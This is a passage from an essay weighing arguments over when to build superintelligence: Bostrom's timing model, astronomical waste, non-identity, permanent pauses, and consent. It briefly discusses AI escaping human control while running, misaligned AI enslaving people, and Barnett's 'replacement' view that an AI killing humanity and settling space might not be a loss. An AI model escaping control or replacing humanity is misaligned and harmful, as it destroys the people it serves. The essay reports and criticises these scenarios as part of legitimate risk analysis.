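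Bostrom's rule is almost identical, except that he replaces the 0.1% chance that humanity ends with the 2.5% chance that a given person dies. This raises the acceptable risk from about 1% to 18.6%. So Binder's answer is more patient than Bostrom's mostly because Binder counts the survival of humanity, while Bostrom counts the survival of individual people. Binder foresaw this difference and warned that people concerned mainly with their own survival would take more risk than is best for humanity. A new safety technique could even make extinction more likely if it lowered the risk just enough to persuade such people to launch.

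The economist Charles Jones asked a related question in 2024. In his model, AI speeds up economic growth but has the same chance of killing everyone in each year that it runs, and a planner must decide when to switch it off. As Bostrom summarizes it, the answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. Someone with twenty coats gains far less from another than someone with one does, and it would be foolish to risk everyone's life for that small gain. Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI also makes them live longer. This supports Bostrom's decision to build his case on longer lives rather than prosperity, and suggests that lost prosperity, the other half of the delay argument, could justify far less risk on its own.

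None of these models can show how fast safety research will reduce the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) focuses on this uncertainty. In its model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling and not to delay AI so long that a rival catches up. In the main scenario, the last stage of development takes 18 months at full speed, and the regulator can add up to 12 more. To stay under the ceiling, researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, this takes at least 17 months when a company devotes all its computing power to it. If research is less than 57% as productive as that, no policy can keep both promises.

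One policy that can keep them is to do only safety research at first and then follow the normal course of development. Even if safety research were only just productive enough for this to work, the chance of catastrophe would be 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures rest on forecasters' opinions, not measurements, and Gan doesn't put a value on lives lost to delay. But Gan's model does include a danger that Bostrom's basic formula leaves out. A powerful system can escape human control at any time while it is running, so a company that pauses development but keeps running its latest model still takes a risk every month.

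### What the result depends on

The figure of 1,400 years attracts the most attention. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported in November that Bostrom thinks advanced AI could eventually raise average life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years, and that he called the estimate theoretical. One commenter on the working paper complained that the number was arbitrary, and that a million years would have made an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. The second claim is wrong about the timing formula, because replacing 1,400 years with a million only shortens the best wait at an initial risk of 50% from 9.4 years to 9.1. Once the possible lifespan is very long, extending it further barely changes the best wait, because a person already wants above all to survive long enough to benefit.

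The best wait is much longer if superintelligence would extend lives by less. If it added only 20 years, the best wait would be about 11 years at an initial risk of 20%, and over 19 years at 50%. Launching would then be worthwhile only once the risk had fallen to about 6%. Bostrom's case for urgency, like Decker's argument, therefore depends on whether superintelligence would more or less abolish aging.

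As with Barnett's figures, how soon the cures arrive matters less. If people kept dying at today's rate for 20 years after the launch and only then stopped aging, the acceptable risk in the basic model would barely change. But for people who discount the future at 3%, the same lag would cut the acceptable risk from 15% to 7%.

Medicine might also make great progress without superintelligence. Bostrom points out that if we expected deaths from aging to fall by 90% within five years, it could make sense to wait 50 years, since most of us would still be alive at the end. In the basic model, a tenfold fall in the death rate reduces the acceptable launch risk from 18.6% to under 2% and, if the initial risk is 50%, lengthens the best wait from nine years to 32. The effect is weaker for impatient people who expect life after the launch to be much better as well as longer.

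Another commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it is the obvious other way to save the same people. This is a good objection, because the estimate could matter more than several of the refinements he works out in detail. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said progress had been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and treated this as another reason to make any pause as late as possible.

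The fiercest criticism was of the decision to count only people now alive. One critic compared this to planning for someone willing to kill anyone to stay alive, and said the choice of moral view had settled the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that he did not think the view was correct on its own, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments act on an even narrower view, caring little about foreigners and even less about people not yet conceived. The critic cited climate policy and nuclear waste storage as counterexamples. Bostrom answered that governments spend far less on these than on amenities for present voters, and that they also fund benefits for those voters with debt that later generations will have to repay.

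He is probably right about the spending. But people can neglect future generations and still care whether there are any. A third commenter assumed, as a compromise, that people alive today would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. In Bostrom's basic model, that sacrifice lengthens the wait from eight months to almost 11 years if the initial risk is 20%. If the initial risk is 50%, the wait grows from 9.4 years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%. A modest concern for future generations therefore changes the wait more than discounting, better lives and caution combined.

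Bostrom's averages hide how unevenly the benefits could be shared, even among people now alive. His calculation assumes that everybody would get 1,400 years. If only one person in ten received the treatment, the average would still be 176 years, which on the now-or-never comparison would justify a 77% chance of killing everyone. The other nine would face that risk and gain nothing. Bostrom also says in a footnote that the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. As one commenter noticed, his arithmetic would then justify a launch that was certain to kill almost 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Before anyone knew who would survive, each person's prospects would be the same as in a launch with an equal chance of killing everyone and otherwise killing no one, but few people would think the two launches morally alike.

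Bostrom treats extinction as the worst outcome. He suggests that humanity could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment than of extinction, perhaps as high as 100%, because a misaligned superintelligence might spare some people. Several commenters thought the possibility of survivors was a reason to tolerate less risk, because a superintelligence, or a few people who controlled one, could keep everyone else alive in permanent servitude. Medicine that prevented aging would prolong each person's servitude. The formula cannot represent this, because no outcome in it scores below zero.

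Bostrom does not present his results as a policy, and he says that nobody can simply choose a launch date. In a note to his online readers, he advised against fixating on the exact numbers. In the working paper he calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the copy he posted for discussion he calls it "plausible". "Plausible" fits the evidence better, because the result depends heavily on a cure for aging that does not yet exist and a rate of safety progress that nobody has measured.

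Like a count of daily deaths, the calculation supports only the claim that delay has a cost, though on some assumptions that cost is very large. The formula depends on when the launch happens, not on who chose the date or whether they had the right to.

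## Astronomical waste and the lives that never begin

Bostrom's timing formula counts only people who are already alive. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, he counted people who might one day live among the stars, and so estimated a far larger loss from delay. Starlight that an advanced civilization could use to support good lives now goes unused, so each year that humanity delays settling the galaxies prevents some of those lives from ever beginning.

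### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom makes his estimate for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to contain about ten trillion (10<sup>13</sup>) stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the population would be 10<sup>23</sup>. If each person lived for a century, every century of delay would lose 10<sup>23</sup> lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives.

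This is his cautious estimate. He gets a much higher one by supposing that future people could be minds simulated on computers. He assumes that a planet-sized computer drawing on a star's energy could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and that a human brain needs at most about 10<sup>17</sup>. Each star could then run 10<sup>25</sup> minds, and the supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>. The loss comes to roughly 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second.

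These numbers matter only to someone who thinks that adding good lives makes the world better, that the value keeps adding up however many people already exist, and that a life in the far future counts as much as one today. Bostrom says the argument can still hold if these conditions are loosened somewhat, for example by a mild preference for earlier lives. Someone who cares about friendship or art, and not only happiness, could reach the same result, since there would be more of those too.

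So far this looks like the strongest case for hurrying. If settling space one second sooner creates ten trillion lives, no hospital or famine relief program can do as much good as faster technology.

### Why Bostrom put safety first

Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses a sliver of the future and extinction loses all of it. Suppose humanity could flourish in space for a billion years. Waiting one year loses a billionth of that. The longest delay worth accepting for a given reduction in the risk of extinction is:

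delay = reduction in risk × length of the future

Bostrom says that because galaxies last for billions of years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space colonization by over ten million years. If the future would last one billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point adds an expected 0.01 × 1,000,000,000, or ten million, years. He therefore advises utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, to "minimize existential risk".

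The number of lives per second does not affect the result of this calculation, because a higher estimate raises the loss from delay and the loss from extinction by the same factor. Anyone who cites the ten trillion figure to show that delay is terrible must also accept that extinction is a billion times worse than a year's delay.

Barnett counts only living people and calculates that a pause must cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasts to be worthwhile. On the impersonal view, assuming a billion-year future, a cut of one ten-millionth of a percentage point per year is enough.

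Bostrom also considered what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. If nobody alive today will live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, extinction is bad mainly because each living person would lose about 40 years of life. He thought that loss was on the same scale as world poverty and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but not overriding. But he thought it unreasonable to put the chance that some living people will survive that long below about 1%, given how poor technological forecasts have been. Those people might live for an immense time with greatly expanded minds. He was unsure how much good this would do them, since Bill Gates doesn't seem vastly happier than people with far less money. If the benefit really is astronomical, even a 1% chance of it is worth a great deal, and a person-affecting utilitarian should care about speed as well as safety.

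That passage already contains the idea behind Bostrom's 2026 timing model, so the later paper is not a change of mind. The 2026 paper still cites the 2003 result that very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view. Bostrom told his online readers that the matching analysis for superintelligence "might never get done".

### How both sides can cite it

The title helps explain why people on both sides cite the paper. Bostrom uses "astronomical waste" to mean what humanity loses by settling space late. According to an online encyclopedia entry titled *Astronomical waste*, authors who use the term to argue for protecting the future usually mean what humanity would lose by never settling space. The researcher Carl Shulman, for example, has used it for the loss if an asteroid wiped us out.

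Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* describes the quarrel between accelerationists and longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, as a family dispute. Both hope for a huge civilization spread across the galaxies. They disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, gives an existential catastrophe from AI a "zero or near zero probability".

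An accelerationist who uses Bostrom's numbers needs something like Verdon's estimate. Dickens (2024), in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, argues that the case for hurrying works only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 0.1% or future generations hardly count. Even that threshold looks too high. If the risk were 0.1% and a delay removed a thousandth of it, the chance of catastrophe would fall by one in a million, which would justify waiting a thousand years for a future of a billion years.

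The other way out is to stop counting future generations, but that also removes the ten trillion lives lost each second, leaving only what living people lose from delay. An accelerationist can therefore keep both halves of the paper only by arguing that delay doesn't make extinction less likely, or makes it more likely. Verdon does say that stagnation is more dangerous than growth. If true, that would be a good reason to hurry, but it is a claim about safety and doesn't depend on the lives that delay would keep from beginning.

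Some people give a more literal reason for haste. Because the universe is expanding, about three galaxies a year pass forever beyond the reach of anything we could send. Some 20 billion remain within reach. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the yearly loss at "about one part in five billion" and sees no case for a desperate rush.

### Whether an early start lasts

Toby Ord, the philosopher who made that estimate, has since asked whether speeding up progress has any lasting benefit. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he draws humanity's future as a curve whose height shows how good things are at each moment. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Bringing all progress forward by a year moves the curve one year to the left.

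The value of advancing progress depends on what ends humanity. Suppose an outside event, such as the death of the sun, ends it on a fixed date, and life by then is five times as good as it is now. Advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's level with one at the final level, a net gain worth four present years. But if humanity ends because it invents something that destroys it, advancing progress also brings the end forward, so we lose a year at today's level and gain nothing in return. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

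The result does not grow with the length of the future in either case. A year's head start is worth the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, as long as the final level is the same. A reduction in extinction risk, however, is worth a thousand times more in the longer future. Ord estimates that, for a species with a million years ahead of it, advancing progress by a year is roughly as valuable as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. He thinks raising the chance of survival by that amount would be much easier, because a one-year advance might take as much effort as everyone on Earth working for a year.

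A delay moves the curve the other way, so the effects reverse. If superintelligence would kill us whenever we built it, postponing it would add years of ordinary life even if safety researchers learned nothing. If the end comes from a cause unrelated to progress, postponing progress is a real and permanent loss. Ord does not say which ending is likelier, and he isn't arguing that progress is bad. He also allows that an advance could help if it let humanity avoid some of the danger in the years it skipped, or if it sped up defensive technologies more than dangerous ones. He objects that historians and economists who praise progress rarely ask whether it also shortens the future.

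### If AI took humanity's place

Ord has explained in an online discussion, *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, that his curves don't measure all the value in the universe. This leaves room for Barnett's objection to applying Bostrom's argument to AI at all. An asteroid that killed everyone could leave the Earth without intelligent life, perhaps for good, whereas an AI that killed everyone would still be there afterwards and could build a civilization and settle the galaxies itself. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for eight billion people, but the stars' resources would still be used.

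David Denkenberger replied that this works only if an AI civilization would be worth almost exactly as much as a human one. With stakes this large, a difference in value of one part in a billion would outweigh everything happening on Earth now. Barnett answered that stopping an AI takeover today doesn't secure human control for billions of years and may only postpone its loss, perhaps by a period that is tiny in astronomical terms. Denkenberger agreed that humanity will probably lose control eventually, but said that even a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping a billion-year future is worth, on average, one year of that future. On Bostrom's cautious estimate, that year contains 10<sup>21</sup> lives.

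Denkenberger's arithmetic is right, but to prefer a human future we also need some evidence that it would be better. Two sealed boxes almost certainly contain different amounts of money, but that gives nobody a reason to choose the left one. The obvious reason to prefer a human future is that AIs might not be conscious. If they felt nothing, their civilization would be, in a phrase of Bostrom's that Barnett quotes, "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry rests on a confusion, since he sees no reason why only biological brains should produce minds that matter. Dylan Richardson, another commenter, considers him overconfident, because AIs might be conscious only in brief bursts or spend most of their existence in pain, and such beings might never build a civilization. Vasco Grilo sided with Barnett, asking whether dinosaurs would have welcomed the extinction that helped mammals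 to flourish.

Nobody can settle this yet. But Barnett's objection requires the two futures to be nearly equal in expected value, and with so much at stake, even a modest suspicion that AIs would feel nothing makes the human future worth far more in expectation. His objection also doesn't cover every way AI could cause extinction. Toby Tremlett pointed out that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI could survive without us. The power plants would then fail and the AI would stop running, so nothing would be left to settle space.

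If the replacement objection succeeded, it would give accelerationists a way they otherwise lack to count the lives lost by delaying space settlement without having to count extinction as a far greater loss. But if AI settlers are as good as human ones, an AI that killed all eight billion of us but settled space one second earlier would have done more good than harm, since that second is worth over ten trillion lives. This conclusion is hard to accept, and Barnett avoids it by resting his case on people alive today.

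### Who is there to ask?

Even if a delay would prevent ten trillion lives a second, the consent claim applies only if somebody bears that loss. But if the delay happens, the people in Bostrom's estimate never exist. They don't lose their lives as a cancer patient does, and they have no interests that a moratorium could harm. They also can't give or refuse consent.

It is harder than it looks to show that delaying AI would leave the people who will exist in the distant future worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and called the difficulty the non-identity problem. Imagine a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby now, although she could give a child a better start if she waited ten years. Her child may have a hard life. But if she had waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, so waiting would not have been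 better for the child she has. As long as his life is worth living, her decision hasn't made him worse off.

Major public decisions have the same effect on a larger scale. Parfit asked how many of us could truly say that we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. A worldwide halt to AI would change where people worked, whom they met and when they conceived their children. After a few generations, probably everyone alive would owe their existence to the halt. They might be poorer and sicker than the people who would have lived in their place, but the halt would not have made them poorer or sicker than they would otherwise have been.

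Racing ahead, like delay, doesn't make any particular person in the distant future better or worse off. If a hasty launch produced a grim but bearable world, the people born into it generations later couldn't say that a slower launch would have been better for them, because different people would have been born instead.

Parfit thought it worse if the people who live have worse lives than those who could have lived instead, even if no one has a personal complaint. Anyone who agrees can count the lower quality of future lives as a cost of delay, and anyone who accepts Bostrom's impersonal view can also count the lives that never begin. By Bostrom's own arithmetic, though, the cost of delay is tiny compared with the cost of extinction.

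The loss of lives that never begin cannot support the claim that delay imposes a cost without consent. The best defense of that claim would be that we can wrong people without making them worse off. If a company buries toxic waste carelessly and it poisons a woman in 2200, she seems to have a grievance even if she would never have been born had the company acted differently. But her grievance depends on her existing and being hurt by the poison, so a person who is never conceived has no such grievance. People who are born during a long halt and later die of cancer will exist, but to have a grievance like hers they would need a right to have others develop the cure, which is much more controversial than a right not to be poisoned.

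The same limit applies to critics of AI companies. They can say that extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, but they can't count those lives among the people whom developers endanger without consent. That group includes only people alive today and any children born before the catastrophe.

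## Why advocates of restraint deny that the two are alike

People who want to stop AI think racing is worse than stopping for people alive today, even without counting trillions of unborn lives. Developers create a new danger, while a pause leaves an old one in place. Extinction would kill everyone at once, including their children, and end everything they were working on. It also couldn't be reversed, whereas a government can lift a halt.

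### The advocates and what they concede

Yudkowsky and Soares see little to weigh up because they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, including the cancer patients whom hurrying is meant to save. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) reports that they compare the effort a ban would need to the Second World War, for which the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make some humans more intelligent and leave alignment to them. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to invent the technique, produce the enhanced people and wait for them to do the research. At today's death rate, over 600 million people would die in the meantime.

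Mowshowitz is much less sure of doom. He thinks alignment could turn out to be hopeless or quite achievable, and he says he isn't a deontologist. He puts the burden of justification on anyone building something that might kill everyone. They need "a damn good reason" to carry on, because the danger comes from them. Barnett puts the burden on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. Both burdens are reasonable, but Mowshowitz's comes first because danger to bystanders is the usual ground for restricting freedom.

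In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) writes that she keeps meeting people who worry about regulating AI too much. She calls the stakes of that "minuscule" beside those of regulating it too little. Clumsy regulation doesn't worry her much either, because it usually slows AI down by accident, which she considers the smaller mistake. This argument is too quick, because clumsy rules could also push the work toward less careful developers, which would be a mistake of the larger kind.

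Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and he is the most willing of these advocates to acknowledge the downsides of restraint. He criticizes opponents who admit that humanity might survive only by slowing down but still refuse to, writing that in that situation "our plan is to die". This criticism doesn't apply to Bostrom, who would also wait if the risk were high and falling.

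Carlsmith grants that restraint delays real benefits and leaves humanity exposed for longer to engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which a safe superintelligence might help prevent. He worries that international restraint would concentrate power or give up a lead to authoritarian governments. He also criticizes advocates who would stop AI over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast the risk is falling, or who want something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes.

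His own estimate starts from the fact that about 0.75% of people die each year, and assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and one percentage point. He thinks this would be easy for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. Barnett's break-even figure was 0.8 points a year, so the two men nearly agree on how much a year's delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile, but they disagree about how much it would reduce it.

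Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's 2.5% yearly death rate is too high. For short delays Carlsmith is right, because Bostrom assumes that the average person, with 40 years left, is equally likely to die in each of them, while most of those deaths will come late. If safety improves by 10% a year, lowering the death rate to 0.75% in Bostrom's basic formula reduces the acceptable risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%, and lengthens the best wait at an initial risk of 50% from 9.4 years to about 20. The true answer lies somewhere between, since the people now alive will become more likely to die as they age during the wait.

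### When everyone dies together

Advocates of restraint count extinction as worse than eight billion separate deaths because it leaves no one to carry on. Ordinarily, when someone dies, her children bury her, her colleagues finish her work and other people go on speaking her language. After an extinction, nobody does any of this.

Parfit, who described the non-identity problem, asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the survivors could rebuild a civilization that might last for ages. But this argument depends on counting people who don't exist yet, so it has little force on a person-affecting view.

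In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live out your natural life, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after you die. You would lose no years, yet he expects that you would be dismayed and that much of what you do now would seem pointless. If he is right, people alive today have a stake in somebody outliving them, and a halt to AI does not threaten that stake.

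Bostrom considers a narrower version of this concern. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers, and he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. They may well do so when the question is whether to favor the young or the old. But the grandmother and her grandchildren all want their family, town and language to go on, and that shared preference doesn't cancel out.

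Carlsmith also doubts that everything should be measured in years of life, because people who wanted what Bostrom's model assumes would be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrived. Hardly anyone lives like that, and he isn't convinced that this is a mistake. And he calls it a "morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when the whole future is at risk.

All of this makes extinction worse, but it doesn't make an ordinary death any less bad. A woman of 35 with leukemia can care a great deal about whether humanity survives and still badly want to live.

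### A second chance for whom?

The former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, extends the point about reversibility from extinction to loss of control. Chimpanzees cannot take the planet back from us, and he thinks humans, "once outclassed", would be in the same position permanently. A legislature that banned AI by mistake could repeal the ban the following year.

The obvious reply is that repealing a ban does nothing for someone who died while it was in force. That death is as final as any in an AI catastrophe, and advocates of restraint should say so. But a halt preserves the survivors' ability to change course. After the first year, more than 99 out of every 100 people would still be alive and could decide that the halt had been a mistake, whereas a launch that killed everyone would leave nobody to reconsider it. Still, more of the people who were alive when the halt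 began would die each year it lasted, so for them as a group it would become less and less reversible.

A ban that is temporary for humanity can last the rest of a person's life. Suppose a ban has a 1% chance of ending in any given year. It is almost certain to end within 500 years, a short interruption in the history of a species. But it has a 67% chance of lasting more than 40 years, about as long as the average person has left to live. If the yearly chance of ending is 5%, the chance of the ban lasting more than 40 years drops to 13%.

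A ban that never ended would be different. It might even be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, since humanity could permanently lose most of its potential. Carlsmith supports restraint but thinks it would be a serious mistake never to build superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the common objection that without superintelligence we would "die when the Earth is eaten by the sun". That is several billion years away, so the objection holds only if there is some reason to think that people would never reconsider before then.

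### How a pause might never end

Bostrom offers a few reasons why a delay might be extended repeatedly. One is that people feel an immediate downside much more sharply than a distant one. A swimmer who intends to get into cold water stands at the edge and thinks "not yet". When the date for launching superintelligence arrives, the people in charge might likewise decide to wait a little longer, and do so again when the new date comes.

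The same thing could happen even if everyone were consistent. Suppose people who are neither very old nor very sick always make the decision. Waiting a few decades suits them, since they will probably live to see the launch. By the time they are old or sick and want to hurry, younger, healthier people have replaced them, and waiting suits those people too.

This second mechanism does not fit current politics well. An international ban would need the agreement of the United States and China, whose leaders are 80 and 73. Bostrom himself thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement if several parties could launch. He is more worried about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over the launch date. Under a tightly enforced global ban, no rival could end the delay by launching. He also thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it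 comes from a popular movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

We can use Bostrom's basic formula to calculate how high the chance of a pause becoming permanent would have to be before pausing was no longer worthwhile, if we suppose that a permanent pause leaves the average person with the ordinary 40 years to live. The table compares an immediate launch with a pause of the ideal length that might become permanent, assuming that the launch risk falls by 10% a year.

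| Risk of a launch today | Ideal pause | Chance of permanence that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 0.08% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 24% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 69% |

At a risk of 20%, the ideal pause gains so little that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it becoming permanent is too much. At 80%, a pause would be worthwhile even if it were more likely than not to become permanent. People who think the risk is moderate and people who think it is enormous can therefore agree on how likely that is and still disagree about whether to pause.

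### Would anyone start again?

wolajacy, who expects a pause to frighten investors away, considers permanence worse than a moderate existential risk. The likely result of a pause would be an "AI winter", a long slump in funding during which progress would depend only on the slow improvement of computer chips.

Grace finds it strange to worry that stopping AI now could mean never building it. She compares this to a person on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case he can never get warm again. "Forever is a long time", she writes, and people are unlikely to forget about a technology as good as its supporters say. She also asks why the present generation should trust itself so much more than later ones that it would make a huge sacrifice to keep the decision for itself.

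The comparison assumes that the man is already on fire, which defenders of AI development dispute. But her main point doesn't depend on it. By wolajacy's own account, chips would keep getting better, and software would probably improve too. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and he expects this to slow during a pause. If it slowed to a quarter of that speed, ten years would still cut the computing power needed to about a thirteenth. Investors would then need far less money than they do now to get the same result.

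Falling costs also make a long halt hard to maintain. Carlsmith calculates that if costs keep falling at the current pace, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Inspectors can find a large data center much more easily than they can tell whether a few researchers in another country are improving their algorithms. He thinks governments could maintain a ban on computing power for at least a few years, but doubts they could do so for decades. Stopping secret research everywhere would require surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

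If a ban is loose enough to avoid that surveillance, people will probably find ways around it before it becomes permanent. A ban that governments enforce so thoroughly that nobody can evade it is the one to fear, and Yudkowsky and Soares would need such a ban if their plan takes several decades.

### What lifting a pause would not undo

Even a pause that ended on time could leave the world worse off. Bostrom lists several harms a pause could do that repeal wouldn't reverse. If a pause came too early, people might conclude it was pointless and refuse another when they needed one. Warnings would have a similar effect if everyone ignored them and no disaster followed. Research could move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries. A ban with an exemption for national security could move it into the military, with less public oversight and more interest in weapons. The agencies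 that enforced the ban could push governments in a totalitarian direction, and might be hard to get rid of afterwards.

He also worries about an "overhang", in which chips and algorithms improve while nobody trains large models. Developers could then make a sudden leap once the ban ended, and society would have had no practice with the systems in between. In an extreme case, the ban would hold until a home computer could run a superintelligence, and then no government could control it. The falling costs that would make AI easy to restart would also create this risk.

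Other items on the list concern the pause itself. It could cause a recession, and people who expect no growth may fight harder over existing wealth. Signatories to a treaty might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating, and the dangers of existing AI would continue without better AI that might have helped to address them. Campaigning for a pause could do harm even if it failed, by turning a few supporters violent or by causing AI companies to unite in opposition and sideline their safety researchers.

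Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers, and he allows that a failed campaign might do some good, for instance by bringing more money to safety research. The dangers also can't all happen together. If the work continues in secret, the pause hasn't deprived humanity of superintelligence forever, though it may have put the worst people in charge of building it.

### What happened after earlier halts

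In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Berg's group feared that the experiments could create dangerous bacteria. Researchers met at Asilomar in California the following February to discuss safety rules, and the US National Institutes of Health issued its guidelines in June 1976. The pause had lasted at most about two years. It did not deter investors for long. Herbert Boyer, who had signed Berg's letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech two months before the guidelines appeared, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

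In the second case, which took longer, the US government paused new funding in October 2014 for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a procedure for reviewing such work. Flu researchers had already begun a voluntary pause in January 2012, which they said would last 60 days but which lasted a year.

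The halt in nuclear fuel reprocessing, by contrast, outlasted the government's ban. In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing, which recovers plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel, because the plutonium could also be used in bombs. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but the owners of a nearly finished plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, abandoned it two years later, and for decades afterwards no American company reprocessed fuel commercially.

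Companies had little reason to return to reprocessing because it was expensive and new uranium was cheap, so this case supports wolajacy's prediction about AI less than it first seems to. France, which had no such ban, kept reprocessing, and nobody forgot how to do it. The contrast with Genentech supports Grace's view that people return to a technology if it is valuable enough, though it has to be valuable to whoever pays for it. A superintelligence that could cure aging would surely be valuable enough.

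Three or four cases can't yield a probability, and none of them closely resembles a global ban on superintelligence. Berg's pause covered some experiments rather than a whole technology, and the gain-of-function pause applied only to American government money. Both ended when officials had written rules, which a committee can do in a year or two if it has to. A ban on superintelligence might have to wait for a scientific discovery, which no committee can promise by a given date. A long ban would not always be a failure, because the fear of permanence is a fear that a ban will outlast the danger. If superintelligence were still likely to kill everyone after thirty years, it would be right for the ban to continue.

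Whether a ban would be permanent depends a good deal on how it is written. Irving's conditional pause ends if other companies don't join in. Lifland wants to pause AI research now and negotiate an international slowdown, but he would resume, as slowly as possible, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. The objection that a ban would be permanent is much stronger against the open-ended treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

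Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, as one protection against institutions that entrench themselves. These clauses help, but they don't guarantee that a restriction will end. In December 2015 Congress used a one-year spending law to stop regulators from considering trials of gene-edited human embryos, and it kept renewing the clause in later years. A stronger safeguard would be to agree in advance on the tests that an AI system must pass before the ban ends. If researchers could name tests that both sides accepted, that would settle most of the argument about whether a ban would become permanent. So far they can't, and the same lack of knowledge makes it hard to say that building superintelligence is safe.

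## The view that both courses need authorisation

Until researchers can name the tests that would end a ban, somebody has to decide without those tests whether to build superintelligence or stop it. Either decision affects everyone on Earth, including people who would have chosen the other one. On one view, who may decide therefore matters at least as much as which choice saves more lives. On this view, neither a company that wants to launch nor a government that wants to forbid it may act on its calculations alone.

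### Permission from eight billion people

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi reaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would refuse. He adds that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

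In medicine, a single patient can refuse some treatments even when many expert doctors disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. But medicine typically deals with one patient at a time, and Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, considers this difference of scale one of the most prominent between medicine and other technology. Under the same rule, if only one person in a million objected to superintelligence, about 8,200 people could each veto it.

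Häggström therefore doubts that informed consent can govern large engineering projects. Giving everyone affected a veto would prevent anyone from building anything big and stop the technological progress that made people rich, but without one, some people would have to live with projects they never agreed to.

He still thinks AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent" before they go ahead, partly because even a successful launch would upend the job market and the rest of society. Getting that consent would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters who understood it, and in August 2025 he saw neither.

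In 2026, Häggström complained in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper on timing contains "not a word about consent", and called the omission shockingly elitist. He thinks anyone building superintelligence should first obtain agreement from at least "a solid majority of the world's population". In Bostrom's defense, his paper asks when a launch would be best for people, and a surgeon can work out which operation is best without the patient's consent. But the surgeon needs consent to operate, so the comparison with surgery, which Bostrom chose himself, supports Häggström's view.

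### When everyone has a veto

The underlying argument comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that we would all block one another if every risk needed the actual consent of everyone exposed to it. You could forbid me to drive through your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal because the smoke reaches me. Hansson calls this "a society of stalemates".

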